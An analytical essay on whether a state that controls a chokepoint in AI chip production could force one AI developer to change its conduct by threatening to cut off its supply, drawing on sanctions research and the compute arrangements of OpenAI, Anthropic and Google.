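# Foreign Sanctions and Chip Supply Cut-offs Against a Single AI Company

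## The chip supply chain behind an AI company

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and run their models on specialised processors called AI accelerators. Many thousands of these chips work together in data centres to provide computing power, which the industry calls compute. The developers do not manufacture the chips. American firms design most of them, but making them requires machines, materials and factories that belong to a few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and includes at least one step that only one company in the world can perform.

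Governments have already exploited this kind of dependence, mostly against whole countries. The United States and its allies have spent years trying to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China. One of the four states could conceivably threaten the chip supply of a single AI company, most plausibly an American one, unless the company changed its conduct, for example by halting the training of a model the state thought dangerous or by letting inspectors in. A supplier state is a state with that kind of control over chip production. The target company is the AI developer it tries to coerce, and the host state is the country where the developer is based and whose law governs it. Whether a supplier state could make one AI company change its conduct this way depends first on how many parties handle a processor before an AI developer can use it.

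### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market shares along the whole chain and found that Nvidia, a Californian company, supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. Nvidia owns no chip factory. Its engineers design processors with specialised software, which is also largely American, and send the finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

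The foundry's most important machine, the lithography machine, comes from ASML, a Dutch company. It projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc, or wafer, coated with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where light strikes it. The foundry washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon underneath, strips off the remaining photoresist and repeats the process for the next layer. Finer circuits need shorter wavelengths of light. The better machines of the older generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV), use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to what the industry calls the 7-nanometre class. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and print the classes below that, which include current AI accelerators. Nikon and Canon of Japan still compete with ASML in DUV, but ASML has no competitor in EUV.

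*Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay on Dutch bargaining power by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how EUV light is made. A laser hits a droplet of molten tin twice, heating it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, and repeats this 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the resulting light, so the machine has to steer it through a vacuum with mirrors that only Zeiss, a German optics company, can make. The light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and uses lasers from Trumpf, another German firm. A "Dutch" machine is therefore partly German and partly American, which complicates any Dutch decision to withhold one.

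Japan's role is less visible. Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are the two largest makers of silicon wafers, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and JSR supply most of the advanced photoresist. Both materials cost little compared with a finished accelerator, but a foundry cannot make chips without them.

The foundry is almost always TSMC, of Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of world foundry revenue at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4 percent for SMIC of China. Counterpoint Research, another market tracker, put TSMC at 73 percent for the first quarter. Both figures cover all foundry-made chips, including those for phones and cars, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI processor production. TSMC's production lines for the 5/4- and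 3-nanometre classes were fully booked. A customer that lost its place there would struggle to find another, and TSMC could easily fill the gap.

The often-quoted claim that Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge processors goes back to a 2021 source and may be out of date, because TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

An accelerator also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor. Essentially all of it comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reported that SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. These shares change quickly. Samsung had only 21 percent a quarter earlier, and SK Hynix had 64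 percent the year before. Memory makers also depend on the Netherlands. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reported that the Dutch company ASML sold €8.4 billion to memory makers in 2025, compared with €16.1 billion to makers of processors and other logic chips.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit. TSMC does about 90 percent of this as well, so a processor made by another foundry might still have to pass through its plants. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, then build the packaged accelerators into servers for data centres. The largest data-centre operators are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold 63 percent of the market for cloud computing, or rented computing power.

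The AI developer is at the end of the supply chain. Google owns its data centres and designs its own accelerators, but many developers rent computing capacity. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that newer AI firms often depend on infrastructure from a few incumbents, who may also be their investors and competitors. So the company a supplier state wants to influence may never have bought a chip from anyone in that state, because its infrastructure provider, or that provider's supplier, bought the chips instead.

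| Step | Leading firms | Where they are based | Share of the world market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | 74% (three firms, 2025) | Akimitsu |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | United States | about 86% (2025) | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and three others | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | 90% (five firms, 2025) | Akimitsu |
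| Foundry work, all chips | TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% (second quarter of 2026) | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 50%, 33%, 18% (second quarter of 2026) | Jie |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% (2025) | Akimitsu |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | 63% (three firms, 2025) | Akimitsu |

### What makes a step a chokepoint

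A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that one or a few firms control and that is very hard to replace. A large market share alone does not make a firm indispensable, since customers may be able to switch suppliers once they have a reason to. Dylan gives three tests for a chokepoint: the product has few substitutes, new producers face high barriers to entry, and customers cannot easily innovate around it.

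ASML's EUV machines pass all three. No other company sells them. Estimates of the technology's development cost run to tens of billions of dollars, and money alone would not be enough to reproduce it, because much of what ASML's engineers know comes only from experience working with the machines at customers' plants. The alternative most often mentioned is nanoimprint, which stamps the circuit onto the wafer instead of projecting it with light. Canon has invested in it for years, but the stamps still wear out too fast.

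High-bandwidth memory is a more awkward case. No single memory maker is irreplaceable when Samsung can gain twelve points of market share in three months. But a government thinks about the firms on its territory together, and the two South Korean companies hold 83 percent between them. A standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), makes the difference visible. It adds up the squares of the market shares $s_i$:

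$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Based on the latest market shares, high-bandwidth memory scores about 3,900, counting each firm separately. If the South Korean government gave SK Hynix and Samsung the same order, they would effectively be one supplier and the score would be about 7,200, not far below the 8,100 that Akimitsu gives for advanced packaging.

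The same index is low at the other end of the chain. Akimitsu puts cloud computing at 1,410 and the use of frontier AI models at about 1,150, with no provider above 19 percent. (The usage data come from OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests to different models, so they are a rough proxy.) If one developer lost its compute, its customers could switch to a dozen others. This suits a supplier state, because a cut-off would hurt users much less than the company. Losing those customers to rivals would add to the pressure on the company.

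Akimitsu also explains why a chokepoint is dangerous even when the input is cheap. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If photoresist made up one percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only about one percent, but losing the supply would stop production. Akimitsu makes this argument about minerals such as gallium, but it also applies to photoresist. A supplier state that wants leverage would have to threaten to withhold the input, since raising its price would have little effect.

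Policy researchers identified these dependencies years ago. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an early brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, identified lithography as the primary chokepoint in China's chip supply and proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict it together. More recently, Chatham House, the London policy institute, has described ASML as a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands and advised other middle-sized powers to look for a specialism of their own. The first proposal concerns denying technology to a rival country and the second concerns a state's general standing, so neither addresses pressure on a single company.

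### Denying a country and denying a company

Denial means stopping an input from reaching a target through an export control, a sanction or an informal order to the firm that makes it. The most common tool is the export licence, which is a government's permission to send certain goods abroad. The government usually defines these goods by technical specification. In June 2023, the Dutch government began to require licences for DUV machines that can align layers of circuitry to within 1.50 nanometres. A rule like this covers every foreign buyer of the machine, but officials can approve one buyer's licence and refuse another's.

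An end-user control applies to particular recipients. The best-known example is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names parties that may receive specified goods only under licence. Its most famous entry is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. ASML is subject to controls on both products and recipients. According to its *Strategic report* for 2025, it needs licences for all EUV systems and some DUV systems, and separate US rules require licences for dealings with certain Chinese entities.

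A US list alone would mainly restrict goods from the United States. The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Since advanced foundries everywhere use American tools and design software, a Taiwanese company may need US permission to fill an order from its own factory in Taiwan. A related rule covers foreign goods that contain American parts. In October 2023, the US government extended its controls to certain ASML machines with any American content if they were going to advanced chip plants in China. The US rule stopped applying to those machines after the Dutch government aligned its own controls in September 2024.

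Secondary sanctions penalise third parties that keep dealing with the target, typically by shutting them out of the sanctioning state's market or financial system. A cloud company that went on renting servers to a sanctioned AI developer could face sanctions itself, even if its own government had no objection to the contract.

A supplier state could in principle use any of these tools against a country or a company, but they work better against a country. China produces about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. To enforce a ban like that, officials mainly need to know where a shipment is going, whereas a ban on one AI company requires them to know who will eventually use the goods. Accelerators shipped to a data centre in Virginia might serve any of several developers, and the operator can reassign the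 computing power long after the shipment has left port. Singling out one company is even harder further up the supply chain. ASML made 38 percent of its 2025 sales to two customers, both of which make chips for many other companies.

Targeting a single company has the advantage of keeping the dispute small, at least on paper. The supplier state can say that it has no quarrel with the host state or the rest of the industry, and its exporters lose one end customer instead of a national market. The four supplier states differ in whether their laws permit such a measure.

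### Where the host state stands

The host state may defend the company, which would put the supplier state in a dispute with another government. For an American company, that government is the United States, which has chokepoints of its own: the light source in every EUV machine, the design software, and Nvidia's processors. It can also bargain with tariffs and security guarantees. The AI company could then let the US government argue its case.

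The host state may instead stand aside, or even agree with the complaint. The company would then face the supplier state with only its own money, lawyers and stockpiles, and the supplier state would have much less to fear. The US government, for example, might agree that an American company was behaving dangerously but have no law that fits the complaint, or lack the votes to pass one. Some officials might then be glad to see a foreign state apply pressure that they could not. A host state that ignores a warning to one of its companies may also change its position once shipments stop and investors start to complain.

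## When a threat to cut off supply works

A supplier state gains most from a threat it never has to carry out. If the target company complies, exporters lose no orders and the host state has less reason to retaliate. The company will comply only if it expects to lose more by refusing, so the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other.

### Control over the hubs of a network

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gave this kind of leverage the name that most scholars now use. The political scientists Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to become lopsided, with a few hubs having far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from whatever passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Liberal theorists of international relations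 had tended to argue instead that trade and finance make countries depend on each other, which limits how far either side can coerce the other.

A state with authority over a hub also needs domestic institutions that can make the hub obey. In financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange payments with each other, the United States and its allies had both the authority and the institutions, so they could collect information and exclude a country. On the internet, the United States could make the hub companies hand over information but had no institutions for ordering them to shut other states out. A supplier state that wanted to cut off one AI developer would need to be able to do both, because it would have to know which chips were going to that developer and have a law that let it stop them.

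*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, or hegemon, that makes demands on foreign governments or firms over which it has no legal control. They comply only as long as losing the relationships under threat would hurt them more than meeting the demand. Foreign banks obey American secondary sanctions for this reason, even when the business they give up is legal at home. The hegemon is especially powerful because it can punish defiance on one matter by cutting off several things together, such as access to dollars and to semiconductors. The Netherlands or South Korea could make one very strong threat but would have much less else to cut off.

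How strong the single threat is depends on substitutes. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025), the same three economists work out what a country loses when a hegemon refuses to sell it certain inputs:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\beta}{\sigma - 1}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\Omega}\right)$$

The loss is the fall in the logarithm of output. Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes to the withheld inputs, σ measures how easily other inputs can replace them, and β, between 0 and 1, describes how output grows with the scale of production. If the withheld inputs make up a fifth of spending and β is 0.8, output falls by about 4 percent when they are easy to replace (σ = 5), by 30 percent at σ = 1.5, and by 83 percent at σ = 1.1. The formula does not apply when σ is 1 or less, because losing any one input then stops production.

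The formula describes a country, but the same reasoning applies to a company. An AI developer spends heavily on compute and cannot train a large model without it, so both terms in the formula make it more vulnerable. Its best protection is a seller that the supplier state cannot restrict. Clayton and colleagues add that targets expecting a threat rearrange their purchases in advance, which weakens the threat.

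### The company's choice

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. It is illustrative, and so are its numbers. Complying with the demand costs the company C, for example the revenue it gives up by halting a training run while its rivals carry on. Denial costs it L. The company expects denial with probability p if it refuses, and with probability r even if it complies. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of p × L, and complying has an expected cost of C + r × L. The company complies when

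$$(p - r) \times L > C$$

Let L be 100, C be 30 and r be 0.1. If the company puts the chance of denial after a refusal (p) at 50 percent, the left side is 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is more than 30, so it complies. At 35 percent, the left side is 25 and it refuses. The tipping point is 40 percent. The left side also limits what the supplier state can demand. At p = 0.5, the company would reject any demand that cost it more than 40.

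A threat needs reassurance as well as credibility, because the company's incentive to comply depends on the difference between p, the chance of being cut off if it refuses, and r, the chance if it complies. Suppose the supplier state convinces everyone that it is serious, raising p to 0.9, but behaves so erratically that the company sees a 70 percent chance of being cut off even if it complies. The difference is only 0.2, so the company refuses, although it is almost certain that it will be cut off.

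Several things could raise r. The supplier state might make a second demand once the first had worked, or a new government there might reopen the matter. If the original demand was vague, the company could not be sure it had complied. Sanctions also take a long time to lift. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn 2022), a presentation on targeted sanctions, gives the example of North Korea, which would have no reason to give up its nuclear weapons if the regime expected little economic benefit afterwards. A supplier state could lower r by stating exactly what would satisfy it, naming who would verify compliance, and issuing export licences that took effect on the day of compliance. It could also reduce C by offering the company something, such as an earlier place in the queue for chips.

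L is a single number here, but in practice it would depend on how long the cut-off lasted and how much compute the company already had.

### The supplier state's choice

The company's estimate of p depends on what it thinks the supplier state would do after a refusal. By then the threat has failed, and carrying it out would also hurt the supplier state. Clayton and colleagues describe this as a familiar problem in game theory. A government may sincerely promise to punish defiance but prefer not to when the time comes, and a target that foresees this will ignore the promise.

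In the model, the supplier state carries out the threat only when its gain exceeds its lost sales plus the expected damage from retaliation. For example, the gain might be 20, the lost sales 5 and the damage from retaliation 60. If the chance of retaliation is 50 percent, the expected loss is 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 35, which is more than the gain, so the threat is not credible. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11, and the threat is credible. The gain equals the expected loss when the chance of retaliation is 25 percent.

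The company has to guess these figures. A p of 0.5 could mean that it sees an even chance that the supplier state fears retaliation little enough to act. The host state can therefore protect the company without retaliating if it persuades both the supplier state and the company that the chance of retaliation is well above 25 percent. A host state that privately shares the complaint can instead strengthen the threat by letting both know that it will stay out.

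Lost sales matter less in this example, because at a 10 percent chance of retaliation they could more than double and the threat would still be believable. They may also be small in practice if the exporter is fully booked, as TSMC is. The retaliation figure of 60 is a placeholder, and the result is very sensitive to it.

A government that expects to make similar threats in future may accept a loss now to punish a company that has already said no, partly so that later targets believe it. This works well for the United States, which threatens many parties every year, and less well for a state that might make such a threat once in a decade, although the other AI developers would certainly be watching.

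The rest of the gain depends on what the supplier state demands. An AI company that loses its supply of chips will sooner or later have to train smaller models or fewer of them. If the supplier state wanted to stop a dangerous training run, a cut-off could achieve some of that even if the company never gave in. But a cut-off would not by itself produce inspections, just as an embargo over human rights does not by itself free prisoners. A threat to deny chips is therefore more believable when the supplier state wants the company to do less computing than when it wants access or information.

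### Why successful threats are hard to count

Sanctions researchers mostly study sanctions that governments actually imposed. If the model is right, these cases give a poor picture of threats, because a target that believes the threat and finds the demand bearable complies before the government imposes anything. The remaining cases disproportionately involve targets that doubted the threat or had strong reasons to resist.

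A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose governments make 100 threats and 60 targets comply at once. Governments back down against 20 of the 40 that refuse and sanction the other 20, and 5 of those sanctioned eventually give way. Anyone counting only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25 percent, although 65 of the 100 threats worked.

But the same 25 percent would appear if only 5 targets had complied at once and governments had backed down 75 times, in which case only 10 of the 100 threats worked. Failed bluffs go unrecorded, as quiet successes do. The selection argument is a good reason to distrust low success rates, but it is not evidence that the true rate is high. Threats against a single company may be especially hard to find, since the company would want to avoid alarming its investors and the supplier state would want to avoid provoking the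 host state.

### The record of sanctions against states

The best-known attempt to measure the success of sanctions began in the early 1980s at what is now the Peterson Institute, a research centre in Washington. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott collected cases, judged how far each target had moved towards what the sanctioning government wanted, and looked for the conditions that went with success. Their 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, or 34 percent. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) extended the list to 174 cases up to 2000, and the success rate stayed at about a third. The list includes some threats, such as the one the United States and the Organization of American States made against Ecuador after a coup in 2000. Pleasing voters at home does not count as success on their scale, as one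 of the researchers explained in Cato Unbound.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted 5. He argued that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others. In 8 he found no evidence that the target had conceded, 6 were not economic sanctions by his definition, and 3 were unclear. That leaves a success rate of about 4 percent. Elliott defended the original study in a 1998 exchange that included Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, found statistical problems in the original analysis serious enough to affect its policy advice, and reanalysed the data with a method suited to outcomes ranked on a scale.

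Much of the gap between 34 and 4 percent comes from definitions. Pape counted only attempts to change a government's political behaviour by making the whole country poorer, and he wanted to know what sanctions could do without military help. He excluded trade disputes, though he accepted that economic pressure can be useful in them. A threat against one AI company does not fit his definition, because the target is not a state and the aim is not to impoverish a country.

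His reasons for expecting sanctions against states to fail suggest that a company should give way more easily. He argued that states hold out because nationalism makes people willing to suffer, competent administrations find substitutes, and rulers can shift the pain onto groups without power. A company has investors and customers who can leave, and it cannot tax anyone. However, its host country may be able to provide all three defences if voters and officials come to see the threat as an attack on the country.

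Targeted sanctions are closer to the case of a single company. Governments turned to them after the broad embargoes of the 1990s, above all the one against Iraq, hurt ordinary people. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017) explains the reasoning, citing the political scientist Daniel Drezner's survey of this shift. Harm to the people who make the decision is thought to matter more than the total damage. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) gives a success rate of about 20 percent for most targeted sanctions, compared with about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions. Some of the difference may arise because governments choose milder tools for issues they care less about.

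### What sanctions did to Russian companies

Those rates measure how often targets changed their behaviour and are a poor guide to how much they lost, which is L in the model. The most detailed evidence on losses comes from the American and European sanctions imposed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, because those sanctions named particular people and companies.

Ahn and Ludema, economists at the State Department and Georgetown University, identified 584 companies targeted by sanctions and found 545 of them in a commercial database, along with 2,392 subsidiaries. They compared these with about 78,000 companies in the same countries and lines of business from 2012 to 2016. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much the sanctioned firms' results changed relative to their peers'. The comparison with peers matters because the oil price collapsed at about the same time and hurt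 much of Russian industry.

On average, a targeted company lost about a quarter of its revenue, half of its assets and a third of its staff relative to its peers. The averages hide a large difference between companies that the Russian government needed and the rest. Ahn and Ludema combined three official lists into a group of 374 "strategic" firms, 40 of which were under sanctions. The estimates, converted from logarithms into percentages, are these:

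| Change relative to peers | Other sanctioned firms | Strategic sanctioned firms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −27% | −1% |
| Assets | −51% | −32% |
| Employees | −35% | −20% |

The Russian government had shielded the strategic firms. A month after the first sanctions, for example, Bank Rossiya received the sole contract to service Russia's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. Ahn and Ludema point out that shielding moves the loss to the state. They put the cost of replacing the strategic firms' lost revenue at $13 billion or more, while Ahn later estimated the full cost of shielding at $77 billion, on top of $95 billion in direct losses. Moving the loss to the state suited governments trying to change Moscow's policy, but it would be a bad result for a supplier state trying to change a company's conduct, since the company would be under less pressure and the host state would have a new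 grievance.

In the model, shielding reduces L. If the host state covered half of the company's loss, L would fall from 100 to 50, and at p = 0.5 and r = 0.1 the left side would be 20. The company would then refuse, whereas it would have complied without help.

In the same study, Ahn and Ludema separated the types of sanction and found that companies that governments had blocked by name showed no significant loss of revenue, assets or staff, only a somewhat higher chance of closing. The large losses were among firms linked to a sanctioned individual and firms under narrower limits on finance and technology. Ahn and Ludema suspect that banks and suppliers, out of caution, had also abandoned the blocked firms' peers, which would hide the effect when the two groups are compared. That is plausible, but it means that the study's averages are the weakest evidence for blocking by name, the measure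 that most resembles cutting off one company.

Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, reached nearly the opposite result. Using data on more than 600,000 firms in Russia from 2012 to 2020, she found that sanctioned firms had 38 percent more capital, relative to other firms, than they would have had without sanctions, because state contracts, subsidies and credit more than made up for the harm. She attributes the disagreement to Ahn and Ludema's inclusion of foreign companies whose Russian owners had their assets frozen. Only about three-quarters of their sample was in Russia, so her objection has some merit. Both results could be right if sanctioned companies did well only where a protective government could help them. The University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023) describes a third study, which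 found modest, temporary losses as firms reorganised subsidiaries, changed suppliers or obtained state help.

Most of these measures restricted finance and dealings with the West in general. The export bans after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 are closer to a chip cut-off because they withheld physical inputs. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combines customs records with company accounts, rail shipments and government contracts. Imports of the banned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 percent. Rerouting through third countries made up part of the loss, so total imports fell by 27 percent through 2023. Russian firms that had relied on the banned products lost 14 percent of their output, and competitors did not make up the difference. Nigmatulina, who found that the earlier sanctions had left their targets better supplied with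 capital, also co-wrote this paper, which found lasting damage when countries withheld the inputs themselves.

Money helps a company much less when it has lost a part nobody else makes than when it has lost its bank. The US government could pay for an AI developer's compute only if someone still had compute to sell to the developer. Russia got replacements through third countries. An American developer might find them in a nearby data centre, where another company had bought the same chips legally.

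## Which links in the chain can single out one AI company

To single out one AI developer, a supplier state has to work through a firm that knows which chips go to that developer and that must obey the supplier state. Few firms meet both conditions. ASML and the Japanese materials makers must obey supplier states but know very little about who uses the chips they help to make. The cloud companies know which developer is using which server, but the largest are American.

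### What each supplier knows about its customers

The foundry decides which chips an ASML machine prints, and it can switch from AI processors one day to phone chips the next. Each machine also runs for many years, so if the Dutch government refused an export license for one, it could not identify all the AI companies that would eventually lose chips.

Makers of photoresist and silicon wafers also don't know which AI company's chips their materials go into. A foundry uses a batch of photoresist for whichever customers are next in the queue. A Japanese supplier could contractually forbid TSMC to use its material for the target company, but only TSMC would know whether it was complying.

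Memory makers are closer to the AI developer in the supply chain. AFP's *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips under $950b US deals* names as buyers Nvidia and Broadcom, an American firm that helps other companies design custom chips and arranges their manufacture. Memory makers test their stacks with a particular processor before they deliver in volume, so they probably know which processor each batch is for. They can identify the AI developer from this if the processor is a custom one that only that developer uses, but they learn little if it is an Nvidia model, because hundreds of companies use the same one.

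A foundry has even better information. Every chip design needs its own masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, so TSMC knows which design it is printing even if Broadcom placed the order for another company. An intermediary can pass off one company's design as another's, as Huawei's intermediary did, but this is difficult when the owner has already announced the processor to the press.

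Nvidia decides which customers get its scarce processors first, so it knows who buys them. But many of the buyers are cloud companies, and Nvidia doesn't control how they divide the computing power among their own customers. The cloud companies have the most complete information. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that they measure each customer's use to bill for it and could cut off access at once.

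A supplier state therefore has its best chance of singling out one AI company at the foundry, and a somewhat weaker one at the memory maker. It has authority over both, and both can recognise some of the target company's chips, but neither can tell which chips in a standard Nvidia order will go to that company.

### The collateral ratio

The collateral ratio is the supply that others lose for each unit of supply that the target company loses. If a measure cuts every customer's supply in the same proportion, and the target company would have used a share *s* of the total, the ratio is

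$$R = \frac{1-s}{s}$$

For a company that would have used 10 percent of a foundry's AI chips, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At a share of 25 percent it is 3, and at 2 percent it is 49.

Suppose a foundry makes 100 units of AI chips a year, of which the target company would get 10. The Dutch government withholds machines and spare parts until output is a fifth lower than it would have been. If every customer takes the same proportional cut, the target company loses 2 units and the others lose 18, or nine times as much. A deeper cut would increase both losses, but the others would still lose nine times as much as the target. If AI chips were only half of the foundry's output, with chips for phones and cars making up the rest, and all production fell by the same proportion, the target company's share of the total would be 5 percent and the other customers would lose 19 times as much as it did.

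Equal cuts are a generous assumption, because a rich AI developer can outbid other customers when chips are short. If the target company lost only 1 unit of the 20, its competitors would lose 19, and the ratio would be 19 even without counting the phones and cars.

Taiwan could instead order TSMC to refuse the target company's own chip orders. The target company would lose all 10 units. Since TSMC's most advanced lines are full, other customers would soon take the freed capacity, so nobody else would lose anything and TSMC would keep nearly all its revenue. The ratio would be about zero. But TSMC would still make the 10 units of chips, and the customers who bought them could rent them to the target company. If the target company rented 6 units, it would lose only 4. A Dutch cut-off does not have this weakness, because the missing chips would never be made.

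The Dutch government might achieve the same precision by offering to keep licensing machines for TSMC as long as TSMC refused to supply the target company. If TSMC agreed, the ratio would again be about zero. If TSMC rejected the offer, the government would have to back down or take nine units from others for every unit it took from the target company. TSMC could work this out too, and might reject the offer because it expected the government to back down.

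### How the leading developers get their compute

The collateral ratio depends heavily on how a company gets its chips, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this in quite different ways.

Until recently OpenAI had no chip of its own that a foundry could refuse to make. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, a processor for inference (running a trained model) that it developed with Broadcom and that TSMC makes. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*, reports that Broadcom had begun deliveries by September and planned to deploy chips drawing 1.3 gigawatts of electricity in 2027 and more than 5 gigawatts in 2028. The chips will go into data centres that OpenAI runs with partners.

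Later OpenAI chips may also come from South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* describes Samsung as a second source alongside TSMC, and Shaik (2026), in *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI*, treats Samsung's manufacturing role as settled. Ehsan notes that OpenAI had not specified whether Samsung would supply memory, manufacture the processors or help design them, and this more cautious reading fits the announcement better.

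OpenAI also deals directly with the memory makers. It signed an agreement with Samsung in October 2025 to expand memory production and has a wider framework with Samsung, SK Hynix and the South Korean government, according to 钟 (2026), in *三星李在镕飞赴旧金山密会奥特曼*, a Chinese trade report. The agreement to expand production does not guarantee delivery, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was back in South Korea, still trying to secure enough memory, according to Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported that neither Samsung nor SK had announced a new memory deal after the visit, and that Samsung had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2027.

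Anthropic rents most of its computing power. The prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, describes its suppliers in unusual detail for an AI developer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion in cloud computing commitments, including at least $389.9 billion with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that moves Anthropic's work between Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic spent years building this software, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier.

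The prospectus also describes a shift to a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment directly from Broadcom. The leased chips are presumably Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps design, since Anthropic does not yet have its own chip.

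Anthropic is working on its own AI chip. In July, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the project was at an early stage, with no design chosen. On 5 August, Anthropic confirmed that it was building a chip team (Liu, 2026, *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*). Two days later, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) named Samsung as the reported manufacturer. OpenAI says it took its Jalapeño chip from design to production in nine months, so Anthropic's chip could be in production before long.

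Google has designed TPUs for years and runs them in its own data centres. TSMC manufactures most of them. Google uses some itself and rents others to customers, including Anthropic.

| Developer | Custom chips | Data centres | What a foundry could refuse to that company alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, for inference | Shared with partners | All Jalapeño production |
| Anthropic | In development | Rented, with some dedicated sites planned | Nothing yet, except perhaps the chips it leases from Broadcom |
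| Google | TPUs, for training and inference | Its own | All TPU production, though Google's tenants would lose chips too |

### Which developer would be easiest to single out

OpenAI is the easiest of the three to single out. TSMC could stop making OpenAI's Jalapeño chip without affecting other developers' processors, and the loss would grow as OpenAI came to rely on the chip. But Jalapeño is for inference, and a supplier state that feared a dangerous model would probably want to stop training. The cut-off would put only indirect pressure on training, because OpenAI would have to either serve users with processors meant for training or serve fewer users. Its managers could choose to serve fewer users if they cared enough about the new model.

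A second foundry would also change which government has leverage. If Samsung made some of OpenAI's processors, Taiwan could no longer block all of them, but South Korea could still withhold the memory installed beside each one.

Anthropic would be much harder to single out. It uses four makes of processor and rents computing capacity from at least four large companies, which also use the same chips for other purposes. If Anthropic used a quarter of all Trainium chips and Taiwan stopped producing them, Amazon and its other customers would lose three chips for each one that Anthropic lost, and Anthropic could move some of its work to TPUs.

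The chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom are a more promising target, because blocking a batch with a single recipient does not harm other customers. If the chips are TPUs, however, TSMC makes them to the same design as Google's, so it would need Broadcom to identify which finished processors were for Anthropic.

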